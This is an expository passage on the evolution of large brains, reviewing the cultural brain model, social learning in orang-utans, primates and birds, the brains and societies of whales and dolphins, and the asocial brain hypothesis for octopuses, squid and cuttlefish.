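An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a risk of 25%. If λ is 1 and the brain is full, the risk falls to 9%. An animal with a brain of size 60 and the same 50 units of knowledge has a risk of 16%, because it has to maintain brain tissue that it cannot fill. Even if that brain is full, the risk is 13%. In this equation, knowledge makes a large brain less dangerous but never safer than a smaller brain that is equally full.

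Larger brains can spread in the model because they lead to more births. An animal's share of the births in its group is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−φ(a − A)))

where *A* is the group's average knowledge. If φ is 0.1, an animal with 10 units more than the average gets about 46% more births than an average one. Knowledge also supports larger groups, because the number of animals a group's surroundings can feed is set at 10*A* + 10.

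Copying beats learning alone, on average, when τ times the model's knowledge is greater than ζ*b*. A model that has a brain of the same size and learned everything alone has about ζ*b* knowledge, so the copier ends up with only τζ*b*. If τ is 0.9, copying is better only when the model knows at least 11% more than the learner would have learned alone.

This is why most simulated species, which started with no social learning and no knowledge to copy, continued to learn mainly alone. Some still evolved larger brains, because a larger brain also improves individual learning.

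In other runs, independent learners built up enough knowledge that copying the best of them worked better than learning from scratch. Social learning then spread, and larger groups offered more knowledge to copy. Sometimes an animal improved by chance on what it had copied, and the next generation chose to learn from that animal. If little knowledge was lost in transmission, it accumulated and favoured larger brains, which could hold still more. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted this runaway growth as cumulative culture once an average animal had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge by learning alone.

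Runaway growth was rare. When the simulations began with animals that learned alone, it required τ to be close to 1 and independent learners good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless. Knowledge also had to improve survival greatly but increase births only slightly. When it increased births a lot, populations quickly evolved big brains for learning alone, lost the variation that social learning could have built on, and often died out. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* describes another model, in which tripling the food supply tripled the population and led to larger brains and richer culture.

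In Muthukrishna's simulations, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 across species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 across those that learned mainly alone. No animal in the model has to keep track of allies or hold a group together, so the correlation that Dunbar found in primates could have arisen without the pressure he proposed. The model also predicts weaker correlations in animals that learn mostly alone. Researchers have tested predictions of this kind on whales and dolphins and on octopuses and their relatives.

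The other correlations are less impressive. Brain size also had a correlation of 0.72 with social learning, but the researchers measured social learning by multiplying *s* by group size, to imitate counts of observations in the field. In the species that relied on social learning, this measure had a correlation of 0.98 with group size, so it provided almost no additional information. The researchers also compared their results with correlations others had already published. The model shows that social learning could have driven brain growth, but testing whether it did requires evidence from real animals.

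### Orang-utans on two islands

There is good evidence that apes with more opportunities to learn from others acquire more skills. *Social learning and evolution*, by van Schaik and Burkart, cites comparisons among wild ape populations and experiments in which apes grew up either without normal company or in close contact with people ("enculturated"). The experiments are harder to interpret than the field comparisons because isolation is stressful, and apes raised by people also get unusual objects and training.

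Wild populations could differ in behaviour because of their genes or habitats. According to *Orangutan culture develops like human culture*, University of Zurich researchers examined this possibility in nine orang-utan populations, using more than 100,000 hours of observations, genetic profiles of more than 150 animals and satellite measurements of habitat. They concluded that cultural transmission could explain the geographic differences.

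None of this shows that social learning changed what apes inherit. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested whether it did in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans, which separated about a million years ago. In the wild, Sumatrans spend more time together, tolerate each other better and have more learned skills. If these differences are old, selection for learning should have been stronger in Sumatra, and Sumatrans should do better on cognitive tests even when both species grow up in similar conditions.

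The researchers tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orang-utans in nine European zoos. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers. Each attempted four to seven tasks that involved objects rather than companions, such as getting honey out of a hole with a tool or moving food through a tube without losing it in a trap. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, group size and the number of zoos an animal had lived in, the Sumatrans' odds of solving a task were almost seven times those of the Borneans. If a Bornean had a 50% chance of solving a task, a comparable Sumatran would have a chance of about 87%.

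Sumatran orangutans were more cautious than Bornean ones. They took longer to taste a new food, handled objects less roughly and opened fewer wrong lids after a colour rule changed. Forss and colleagues suggest that this caution kept them focused on the relevant parts of the problem.

This is the most direct test of the evolutionary claim, and the result matched the prediction. But it compares only two species, so any other long-standing difference between the islands could explain the result. For example, Sumatran forests produce more fruit, which would be important under the ecological hypothesis. Brain size also complicates the comparison, because one Bornean subspecies has a braincase about 14% smaller than the Sumatrans', and the zoos did not record which subspecies their animals belonged to.

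### Social learning across the primates

If social learning makes a large brain worth having, species that do more of it should have larger brains. In *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) reported this pattern across primates. The amount of recorded social learning rose with absolute and relative brain size, lifespan and group size, after allowing for how much researchers had studied each species.

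Two years later, *Correction* (Street, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019) reported an error in the body weights and withdrew three of the results. The method produces a range of plausible values for each link, and the table gives the share of those values that run in the opposite direction to the link. A small share is good evidence for the link.

| Link, with corrected body weights | Species | Values pointing the wrong way |
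|---|---|---|
| Social learning and relative brain size | 150 | 12.7% |
| Relative brain size and lifespan | 112 | 17.3% |
| Relative brain size and group size | 151 | 9.5% |
| Social learning and lifespan | 117 | 0.5% |

They withdrew the first three. The link between social learning and lifespan held up, even without the great apes, and so did the link between social learning and absolute brain size. Support for the hypothesis therefore depends on which brain measure is used, as it does for the social brain hypothesis.

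The lifespan result makes sense if learned skills are worth more to an animal that has longer to use them. But social learning was associated with a long reproductive life rather than a long childhood. After correction, primates with longer juvenile periods had, if anything, less recorded social learning for their body size. This fits poorly with the idea that a long childhood evolved to give the young time to learn from others. Larger-brained primates do have longer juvenile periods, but that could be because large brains take longer to grow.

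### Abilities that vary together

If social learning improves individual learning, species good at one should be good at the other. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging, and took reports of deception from an existing collection. They corrected the counts for how much researchers had studied each of the 62 species.

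All five measures were positively correlated with one another. Social learning had a correlation of 0.55 with innovation and 0.69 with tool use. Reader and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a single score that captured as much of the variation in the five measures as possible. That score had a correlation of 0.84 with extractive foraging, 0.75 with innovation, 0.82 with social learning, 0.74 with deception and 0.88 with tool use. The average of the squared correlations is 0.65, so the score captured 65% of the variation. It still captured 53% after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry.

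They interpret the score as a species' general intelligence, by analogy with the factor that links people's results on different mental tests. Species with higher scores also did better in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, an example of convergence within the primates.

The data call for caution for two reasons. A report of one monkey learning to use a tool from another could count as both tool use and social learning, which would raise the correlation between them. Also, three groups (capuchins, orang-utans, and chimpanzees with bonobos) account for 96% of recorded primate tool use, according to Lefebvre. But tool use and extractive foraging also had a correlation of 0.74, even though no report could count as both. The pattern also remained when Reader and colleagues left out the great apes.

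If the general factor is real, selection for one ability could improve several others. That would support the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but also its rivals, since selection for extracting food might also have improved social learning. The result gives the least support to the social brain hypothesis, because group size did not predict the general score or laboratory performance.

### Parents as teachers and providers

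Crows have fewer companions to learn from than most monkeys, but they have attentive parents. *Extended parenting and the evolution of cognition* (Uomini, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) found that corvids take longer to develop, stay with their parents longer and have larger brains for their size than other perching birds.

The study also describes how young New Caledonian crows learn to use tools. Adults let them watch closely and take their tools, and keep feeding them while they are too clumsy to feed themselves. Young Siberian jays that stay with their parents get food, protection and a chance to learn by watching, and are more likely to survive. In both species, the same adults provide food and chances to learn, so it is hard to tell which of the two made larger brains possible.

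Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Parental provisioning drives brain size in birds* that energy from parents allows larger brains to evolve. A young bird needs a working brain to find food, but it needs food to build that brain. Parents can solve this problem by supplying the energy. Across 1,176 species, brains were larger relative to body size where parents invested more in each chick, as measured by egg size, whether chicks hatch helpless, and how long parents feed them. Adding the adults' ecology and social life improved the prediction only slightly.

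Two of these measures help to separate the effect of food from that of learning. The yolk feeds a chick before it can learn by watching others, so a link between egg size and brain size suggests that energy matters in itself. Young grouse and ducks hatch ready to walk and find most of their own food, but they follow their mother for weeks and could learn from her. They generally have small brains, which suggests that a parent's company is not enough to produce large ones.

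Parental feeding probably removes an obstacle to brain growth, but a bird must still benefit from the larger brain. Griesser and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit is being a better parent. Years of safe practice near an expert could be another part for crows that depend on tools. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* makes a similar argument about people, whose slow-growing children depend on food that adults obtain with culturally learned skills.

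### Whether social learning needs special machinery

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the human version of the hypothesis. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or using a pointing gesture to find a reward.

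| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees and orang-utans | about 68% and 59% | 33–36% |

The children did better than the chimpanzees only on the social tasks, at an age when they had begun to talk but had not been to school. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. The comparison was not quite fair because all the demonstrators were human, so only the children were copying and communicating with their own species. This may explain some of the gap. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens performed much like the apes in both domains, so intelligent animals do not seem to generally share the human advantage in social tasks.

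Other animals may need no special mechanism to learn from one another. A young chimpanzee that stays near a skilled adult finds open nuts, good stones and the right place to use them. It could then learn to crack nuts through ordinary associative learning. Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues (2010) found social learning even in the red-footed tortoise, which lives alone. Tortoises learned to walk around a barrier to reach food after watching another tortoise do it, while those that had not watched failed. A solitary species is unlikely to have evolved a mechanism specifically for copying others.

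Reader and colleagues note that if social learning relies on general processes, animals should pick up many kinds of behaviour socially, as chimpanzees and guppies do. A specialised mechanism might be limited to one kind, such as learning which predators to fear. *What made us "hunter-gatherers of words"* cites the view that, even for humans, differences in social life could explain differences in culture without any biological adaptation for transmitting it.

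Attention and tolerance are probably not enough for cumulative culture, though. In Muthukrishna's model, it appears only when copying is very accurate, and an animal that only notices where others feed will miss most of a complicated technique. Imitation, teaching and understanding what the other is trying to do would all make copying more accurate, and these are the skills on which the children in Herrmann's study did so much better.

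If simple social learning needs no special machinery, it is too common to explain large brains by itself. Guppies and tortoises learn from others but have not become flexible planners. The hypothesis therefore has to rely on differences of degree, such as how many skills there are to learn, how close the young can get to an expert, and how long others feed them while they practise.

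## Brains, societies and cultures of whales and dolphins

Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) include the animals with the largest brains on Earth, yet they have no hands and live without fruit or forests. They last shared an ancestor with primates more than 95 million years ago. If one pressure enlarged the brain in both groups, it must be present in both oceans and rainforests, and social life is an obvious candidate. In Scientific American's *Cetaceans' Big Brains Are Linked to Their Rich Social Life*, Michael Muthukrishna, who helped build the cultural brain model, calls cetaceans "a useful control group" for ideas about human evolution.

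Cetaceans' brains grew sharply relative to body size about 32 million years ago. By then their ancestors had lived entirely in water for about 20 million years, so moving into the water does not seem to have been enough to enlarge the brain.

### Alliances among male dolphins

In Shark Bay, Western Australia, male bottlenose dolphins cooperate at three levels. Two or three males herd a female together, for hours to weeks. They choose these partners from a team of 4 to 14 males, who help one another steal females from rivals and defend the ones they have. Some teams also support other teams. Most of the males in a team are unrelated, and a team can last for decades.

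Connor, Krützen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, studied 121 of these males. Each male spent time with an average of 22 of the others, not counting feeding groups. Males with stronger bonds within their team spent more of their time with females and kept a female for longer, and males with stronger bonds outside the team also kept a female for longer. Team size made no significant difference. An earlier study had found that males with stronger bonds in their team fathered more calves, the kind of benefit researchers looked for but did not find in jackdaw pairs. But healthy males may both attract allies and win females, so the bonds may not be the cause.

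The dolphins keep in touch by sound. According to *Identification and Characteristics of Signature Whistles in Wild Bottlenose Dolphins*, each calf learns a distinctive "signature whistle" in its first year, and close associates sometimes copy one another's. In *Cooperation-based concept formation in male bottlenose dolphins* (King, Connor and colleagues, 2021), researchers played these whistles to 14 Shark Bay males and filmed them with a drone. The males responded to all 20 whistles from teammates and to 15 of 20 from males in allied teams. They responded to teammates for about a minute longer and swam about 20 metres further towards the sound. Neither the time two males spent together nor how often they had herded females together predicted the response.

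King and colleagues conclude that males have a concept of their team based on past cooperation. A male might instead have learned, one whistle at a time, which ones belong to dolphins that help in fights, which would require a good memory but no general concept. *From emotional signals to symbols* notes that some researchers have questioned whether signature whistles exist, but the playback results would be hard to explain if the whistles did not identify the caller.

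### Traditions in feeding

Some Shark Bay dolphins pull a sponge off the seabed and wear it over the snout while they probe the rough bottom for hidden prey. *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation* reports 54 of these dolphins in the eastern part of the bay. Most are female, and calves seem to learn the technique from their mothers. The dolphins forage this way alone, so an animal can use a skill by itself even if it learned that skill socially.

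Killer whale groups differ in their calls, diet and hunting methods. In *The Social Cetaceans*, Fox points out that these differences last a long time even where groups share the same waters. Habitat therefore explains them poorly, though genes could still contribute. Some mothers may teach their calves to catch seals on beaches.

The spread of a feeding technique among humpback whales in the Gulf of Maine provides stronger evidence of social learning. In "lobtail feeding", a whale slaps the surface with its tail, dives in a circle while blowing a net of bubbles, and lunges up through the net with its mouth open. The technique appeared after herring numbers crashed and sand lance, another small fish, became common. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that it spread from one or two whales to 241 of 653 identified individuals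 in 26 years.

Researchers tested whether whales were more likely to adopt the technique if their associates already used it. *Culture and conservation in baleen whales* (Garland, Corkeron and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with social learning had several orders of magnitude more support than models without it. Humpbacks also learn songs from one another, and a song from a neighbouring population can replace the local one within a few months.

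Humpbacks are baleen whales, which generally have much smaller brains for their size than dolphins do. Their traditions therefore pose the same problem for the cultural intelligence hypothesis as social learning in guppies and tortoises.

### The largest brains in mid-sized groups

In *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) made the first systematic comparison of brain size and social behaviour across cetaceans. They built a database of 90 species from encyclopaedias, online databases and published research, and had enough data to analyse 46. They gave more weight to group-size estimates based on more sightings. They then used a statistical method to sort the species into three categories by average group size: those usually seen alone or in temporary gatherings, those in mid-sized groups, and those in "mega-pods" of more than about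 50.

The table shows the results for relative brain size, adjusted for shared ancestry. A coefficient clearly differs from zero only if its plausible range excludes zero.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Log group size, straight line | −0.005 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Log group size, in the curved model | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| Square of log group size, in the same model | −0.041 | −0.06 to −0.02 |
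| Mid-sized groups, compared with the smallest | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Mega-pods, compared with the smallest | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.22 |

A straight-line fit shows no relationship between group size and brain size. In the curved model, predicted brain size changes with 0.27*g* − 0.041*g*², where *g* is log group size. The squared term outweighs the first term in large groups, so predicted brain size is greatest at intermediate group sizes.

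Fox and colleagues suggest that animals in mid-sized groups know one another and interact regularly, while many animals in a mega-pod are strangers. This would fit the Shark Bay dolphins, whose success depended on the strength of their bonds rather than the size of their team. It would also fit birds, in which large flocks are not associated with large brains. But Fox and colleagues based their categories only on the number of animals seen together, so they did not show that the mid-sized groups were closer-knit.

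The difference between mid-sized groups and mega-pods is also uncertain, because their ranges overlap substantially. When the researchers included body size as a separate predictor of brain size, the range for mid-sized groups just included zero (−0.02 to 0.28). Group size did not predict the encephalisation quotient, an older measure that divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body, but Fox and colleagues consider this measure unreliable.

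### Scoring social behaviour

The researchers also searched the literature for eight kinds of social behaviour:

- alliances
- caring for others or their young
- cooperation with other species
- group hunting
- coordinated defence against predators
- social play
- passing on behaviour or information
- complex calls

Researchers recorded whether anyone had reported each kind of behaviour in each species, then combined all of them except defence into a single score. The score captured 70% of the variation in the seven behaviours. It was most closely related to alliances, followed by passing on behaviour or information.

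A species can get a low score because few people have studied it. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores for the number of publications about each species. They gave a species with no reported social behaviour a zero only if it had at least 50 publications, and otherwise left it out. The final score correlated only weakly with research effort (0.25). These steps deal with much of the problem, but the number of publications on any subject only roughly measures how long people have watched a species' social life. Fox and colleagues also warn that the evidence for some behaviours is a single disputed report, while others, such as the spread of humpback songs, are well established. Muthukrishna considers the lack of research on many species the study's main limitation.

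Species with larger brains for their body size had higher social scores (coefficient 2.41, range 0.88 to 3.93). They also ate more kinds of prey (1.36, range 0.31 to 2.41) and lived across a wider range of latitudes. The diet measure was crude because it divided all prey into four types.

Absolute brain size predicted the social score only when the analysis controlled for body size. In primates, social behaviour was more consistently associated with absolute brain size, so cetaceans and primates may not provide quite the same support for the social brain hypothesis. When the researchers put all their predictors of brain size into one model, the social score added almost nothing (0.02, range −0.01 to 0.05). The social score may overlap too much with group size for a sample of 46 species to separate their effects.

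Fox and colleagues think social behaviour and brain size may have reinforced each other, as in the cultural brain model. They used a form of path analysis to infer the direction of causation, but this method cannot establish which came first.

### Brain regions and echolocation

The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton, who co-wrote the primate studies that found little effect of group size, warned in Scientific American against inferring a cause from the correlation. He also argued that researchers should examine particular brain regions, since these can evolve differently. Nocturnal primates, for example, have larger regions for smell than primates active by day.

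Whole-brain size could be especially misleading in cetaceans because sound is so important to them. Dolphins and other toothed whales navigate and find prey by echolocation, making sounds and interpreting the echoes. Fox and colleagues note that hearing takes up a very large share of the cetacean cortex. They attribute this partly to communication, but echolocation could also be a reason.

*Brain size evolution in whales and dolphins* used fossils of baleen whales, which do not echolocate, to show that large brains evolved before echolocation. Echolocation therefore cannot explain the first increase in brain size. Brains later grew separately in several lineages, including oceanic dolphins, and shrank in others, such as right whales. Echolocating whales have tended to have larger brains, so processing sound may have contributed to some of the later growth.

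Comparisons of living species cannot easily separate the effect of echolocation on brain size from that of social life. All toothed whales echolocate and no baleen whales do, so the difference may reflect only one evolutionary event. Fox and colleagues also did not test echolocation as a predictor. But echolocation does not readily explain why brain size would peak in mid-sized groups.

### Whether the brain grew to keep warm

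In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that cetaceans evolved large brains to produce heat. Water draws heat from the body much faster than air does, and neurons work poorly when they cool. Manger, Patzke and colleagues (2021), in *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains*, give the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The oceans cooled about 32 million years ago, around the time cetacean brains grew.
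2. A newborn cetacean needs to weigh more than about 6 kilograms to avoid dying of cold.
3. Larger newborns need larger mothers, and larger mammals generally have larger brains.
4. Brain tissue produces its own heat, so a large brain with specialised heat-producing cells could keep working in cold water.

The fossil record is a problem for the third step. Marino, Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, point out that toothed whales became much smaller during this period, while their brains grew moderately. Cooling should have favoured larger bodies, which lose relatively less heat. Manger also reported that a species' relative brain size was related to the range of water temperatures it lives in. Fox describes a later reanalysis by cetacean specialists, who corrected errors in the temperature data and found no significant relationship.

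Manger and colleagues nevertheless found new evidence that cetacean brains may be good at producing heat. A protein that makes cells release energy as heat was present in about 90% of the cortical neurons they examined in three cetacean species, compared with 35% in 11 related hoofed species. They acknowledge that researchers have not firmly established that such proteins heat the brain. They also acknowledge that genetic studies suggest the gene for this protein no longer works in some cetaceans.

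Even if these brains produce extra heat, the need for heat may not have made them larger. A brain that grew for social reasons would also have to stay warm in cold water. The two baleen whales had the protein in all the neurons counted, while the porpoise had it in only about three-quarters, although baleen whales generally have smaller brains for their size.

### Fewer neurons than expected

Manger's original argument relied partly on the large number of glia, the brain's supporting cells, relative to neurons. Marino and colleagues replied that this ratio is normal for a large brain. Manger later worked on a study that supports them on this point, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The team broke down half a brain into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples. The whale had about as many non-neuronal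 cells as expected for a mammal brain of that mass. The team suggests that glia could still have taken on a role in heating.

The same count weakens the case for exceptional intelligence. The whale's cortex had about 3.2 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. Earlier researchers had estimated 12.8 billion for the whale by extrapolating from counts of no more than 215 neurons per brain.

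In cetaceans and their hoofed relatives, the number of cortical neurons seems to rise with brain mass to the power 0.6, so a brain twice as heavy has only about 1.5 times as many. By this rule, a killer whale with a 6-kilogram brain would have about 4.7 billion of these neurons, fewer than a chimpanzee, which has 6 to 7 billion in a far smaller brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues therefore expect cetaceans to fall between monkeys and great apes in cognitive ability. But they examined one baleen whale, and the figures for dolphins and other toothed whales are extrapolations.

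Behavioural tests are a more direct guide. Marino and colleagues review experiments in which bottlenose dolphins copied unfamiliar sounds and movements, followed instructions whose meaning depended on word order, and recognised themselves in mirrors. One dolphin raised its tail to imitate a person raising a leg. These results are good evidence of flexibility and social learning, but weaker evidence for the rest of the convergent cognitive profile, because the review describes no test of planning like the one New Caledonian crows passed.

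### Large brains and shorter lives

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that animals with large brains live longer, as parrots do. But *Phylogenetically controlled life history trait meta-analysis in cetaceans* (Groot, Constantine and colleagues, 2023) found that cetaceans with larger brains tended to have shorter lives, even after accounting for shared ancestry.

This is also a problem for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, since a long life makes learned skills more valuable. Bowhead whales, a baleen species, can live 150 to 200 years. Groot and colleagues suggest that cetaceans may resemble some social carnivores in which other group members help care for the young. Such help could allow a large brain to evolve without a long life, but it would not explain what the brain is for.

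## Large brains without social life in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Whales and dolphins have both large brains and rich social lives, so octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a better test of whether one could have evolved without the other. They are cephalopods, a class of molluscs related to snails and clams, and they last shared an ancestor with humans more than 560 million years ago. Their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of some vertebrates, and an octopus has up to 500 million neurons.

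Most cephalopods have little to do with one another. Octopuses generally live alone. Many squid swim in shoals, but the Brooks Institute's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025) reports no evidence that they coordinate their hunting. Most soft-bodied cephalopods live for less than two years and die after breeding, so few young meet their parents. Many also eat their own kind, which leaves a young octopus little chance to learn from its neighbours. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, found records of cannibalism in 21 of 79 species and hardly any information about the rest.

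Mating is the main exception. Males compete for females in nearly every species studied, and some use deception. A small male mourning cuttlefish can court a female with one side of his body while displaying female colours to a rival on the other. Observers have seen this only when there was a single rival, perhaps because a second one might see the courting side.

### Puzzles, memory and waiting

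In *Pull or Push?* (2016), Richter, Hochner and Kuba put an L-shaped food container behind a wall with a small hole in it. To get the food, a common octopus had to turn the container at the right moment as it pulled. The octopuses did well, even when they could not see the container, and adapted quickly when the researchers changed its orientation. The researchers concluded that the octopuses understood something about the physical problem. But wild octopuses feel around rocks for hidden prey, so an inherited way of exploring objects may have helped.

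Cuttlefish have done well on tests of memory and self-control. They can remember what they ate, where and how long ago, and use this to decide where to look for food, much as scrub jays do. Some waited up to 130 seconds for a live shrimp when they could have had a less attractive piece of prawn at once. That is longer than capuchins waited in similar tests, though not as long as crows and ravens did. When shrimp were regularly available at night, cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day.

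This last result looks like planning, but the routine was predictable, so the cuttlefish may have learned a habit. The New Caledonian crows faced a stricter test, because the right tool kept changing.

The psychologist Jennifer Mather has argued that octopuses show all four abilities in the convergent cognitive profile. Her example of planning is the veined octopus, which carries coconut shells across the seabed and later assembles them into a shelter. Amodio (2019), in *Octopus intelligence*, replies that an octopus may carry shells only because it associates them with an earlier escape or with feeling less stressed under cover. Mather's evidence for causal reasoning includes octopuses that stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones on their shells, but octopuses could also learn this by association after a few painful stings.

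Flexibility is therefore the best supported of the four abilities. The evidence for the others mostly lacks the controls used in crow studies. It also comes from different species, with octopuses solving most of the puzzles and cuttlefish providing most of the evidence on memory and waiting. In a similar memory test, octopuses relied more on the order of events than on how much time had passed.

Even if cephalopods perform well on cognitive tests, they might not think like vertebrates. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that thinking is inseparable from how an animal senses and moves, so animals with very different bodies are unlikely to have evolved the same mental abilities. Octopuses are an extreme case because up to 60% of their neurons are outside the central brain, and their arms can carry out basic movements largely by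 themselves.

### The asocial brain hypothesis

In the cultural brain model, some simulated species evolved larger brains while learning mainly alone. Basava and colleagues, including Mather and Muthukrishna, developed this result into the asocial brain hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, large brains can evolve without social life, through individual learning in rich, complex habitats. An animal that learns how to get food in such a habitat gains more energy. That energy can support a larger brain, which can store more of what the animal learns.

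Basava and colleagues registered their predictions before testing them:

- Brains should be larger in richer and more complex habitats.
- Brain size should have a weak, absent or negative relationship with social life.
- Larger brains should not go with a clearly later age at maturity, because an animal that learns by trial and error cannot afford to delay using what it knows.
- Species with larger brains should have more varied behaviour.

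The second prediction is easy to satisfy because only a clear positive relationship would contradict it. Still, the social brain hypothesis would predict that relationship.

The researchers went through 3,933 papers and collected data on 115 variables for the 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Their statistical models allowed for shared ancestry, how much scientists had studied each species, and body size, measured by the length of the mantle (the body without the head and arms). The models were Bayesian, so they gave a range of probable values for each effect. They estimated missing data from the other variables.

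The researchers took the logarithm of each brain volume and expressed it in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. The coefficient for seafloor habitat was 0.58, so a species living on or near the seafloor is expected to have a brain 0.58 standard deviations larger, on this logarithmic scale, than an open-water species with the same mantle length. Depth is also on a standardised logarithmic scale, so its coefficient gives the expected change in brain size when depth increases by one standard deviation.

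If one standard deviation were a fourfold difference in brain volume (a figure invented for illustration), a coefficient of 0.58 would mean a brain about 2.2 times as large (4^0.58).

| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% range | Brain volume ratio in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.4) |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.95) |
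| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 | 0.87 (0.70 to 1.06) |
| Living in groups rather than alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 | 0.70 (0.44 to 1.27) |

Seafloor species had larger brains, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Species that never come into shallow water had somewhat smaller brains. Maximum depth is a less reliable measure because it is hard to know how deep a species goes. The uncertainty range for the effect of group living includes zero, so the data do not show whether group-living species have smaller brains, slightly larger ones or brains of the same size.

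Basava and colleagues describe the effect of habitat as about two-thirds as strong as that of body size, which had a coefficient of about 0.75. This comparison overstates the importance of habitat, because the habitat coefficient covers the whole difference between seafloor and open water, while the body size coefficient covers only one standard deviation of mantle length. If half the species lived in each habitat, the difference between habitats would be two standard deviations.

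### How much the comparison can support

The result for social life is a weaker test of the social brain hypothesis than it appears, because the group-living cephalopods were squid and their relatives that swim in schools, usually without lasting bonds between individuals. Supporters of the hypothesis would not necessarily expect large brains in such animals, any more than in large flocks of birds or mega-pods of dolphins.

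Another analysis added a third category for species that tolerate company, some of which gather in the wild or show signs of pair bonding. These species tended to have larger brains than solitary ones (0.37, range −0.02 to 0.79). This may mean little, because the group was mixed and included only 11 species. But the comparison is the closest the data come to testing whether relationships matter, and the result does not count against the idea that they do.

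Habitat is also a rough stand-in for complexity. Shallow seafloors tend to have more food and more kinds of life than the open ocean, but the researchers did not measure how difficult each species' surroundings were. The number of prey types a species eats should capture part of that difficulty. It had no clear relationship with brain size (0.02, range −0.20 to 0.25), but the models had to estimate it for nearly a third of the species.

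Contrary to prediction, species with larger brains did not have more recorded ways of defending themselves (−0.04, range −0.25 to 0.23) or finding food (−0.06, range −0.30 to 0.18). This matters because, under the hypothesis, larger brains evolved to hold more useful knowledge. Records of behaviour are so patchy that a real relationship could have gone unnoticed, but for now the evidence links habitat to brain size and not to intelligence. The results on age at maturity were inconsistent.

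Living on the seafloor could also enlarge the brain for reasons unrelated to problem-solving. Ponte, Taite and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, sorted 52 species into ten groups by the relative sizes of their brain regions and found that the groups partly reflected how the animals live. Octopuses have large regions for controlling their arms and learning by touch, abilities that are especially useful on the seafloor. The analysis that accounted for ancestry included fewer than 30 species, so the link between brain structure and way of life is tentative.

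Measuring body size by mantle length may also be a problem, because it leaves out the arms, which make up much of an octopus's body. Octopuses may therefore seem to have large brains for their size partly because mantle length understates how big they are. Allowing for shared ancestry should remove some of this bias, since related species tend to have similar body shapes.

Basava and colleagues do not claim to have shown that complex habitats caused larger brains. Larger brains may have helped cephalopods move into these habitats, as they seem to have helped birds move into variable climates. Or habitat may be associated with another trait that evolved with brain size. The 79 species in the study are only about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and for most of them brain size was measured in a single animal.

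### Losing the shell

A comparison of living soft-bodied species can suggest why some have larger brains than others, but it says less about why the whole group has large brains. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, propose an explanation that starts with the shell:

1. About 530 million years ago, the protective shell of a snail-like ancestor became a float. Arms and a more centralised brain appeared around the same time, perhaps because the animal needed to coordinate its arms and find its way through open water.
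2. About 275 million years ago, the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid moved the shell inside the body, and those of octopuses lost it.
3. Without a shell, the animals could reach many new habitats and kinds of food, but they were also easy prey.
4. Heavy predation favoured breeding early and dying young. Predators and difficult prey also favoured flexible behaviour and larger brains.

Several comparisons support the link between predation and short lives. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live up to 20 years and breed repeatedly. Vampire squid, which live in deep water with few predators, also breed more than once, and one deep-sea octopus guards its eggs for over four years.

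The link with intelligence is less certain. Several groups of sea slugs also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but did not evolve large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, while some sea slugs already had chemical defences. This explanation is plausible, but it means losing a shell is not enough to produce a large brain.

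The order of events is also disputed. Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019) objected to the proposal in *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?*. Schnell, Ostojic and Fiorito replied in *Shell Loss in Cephalopods*, defending the view that shell loss exposed the animals to new pressures rather than being a by-product of intelligence. Basava and colleagues' data do little to settle the role of predators. The number of predator types was only weakly related to brain size (0.08, range −0.11 to 0.27), and it is a poor measure of how often predators kill.

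### Why learn during such a short life?

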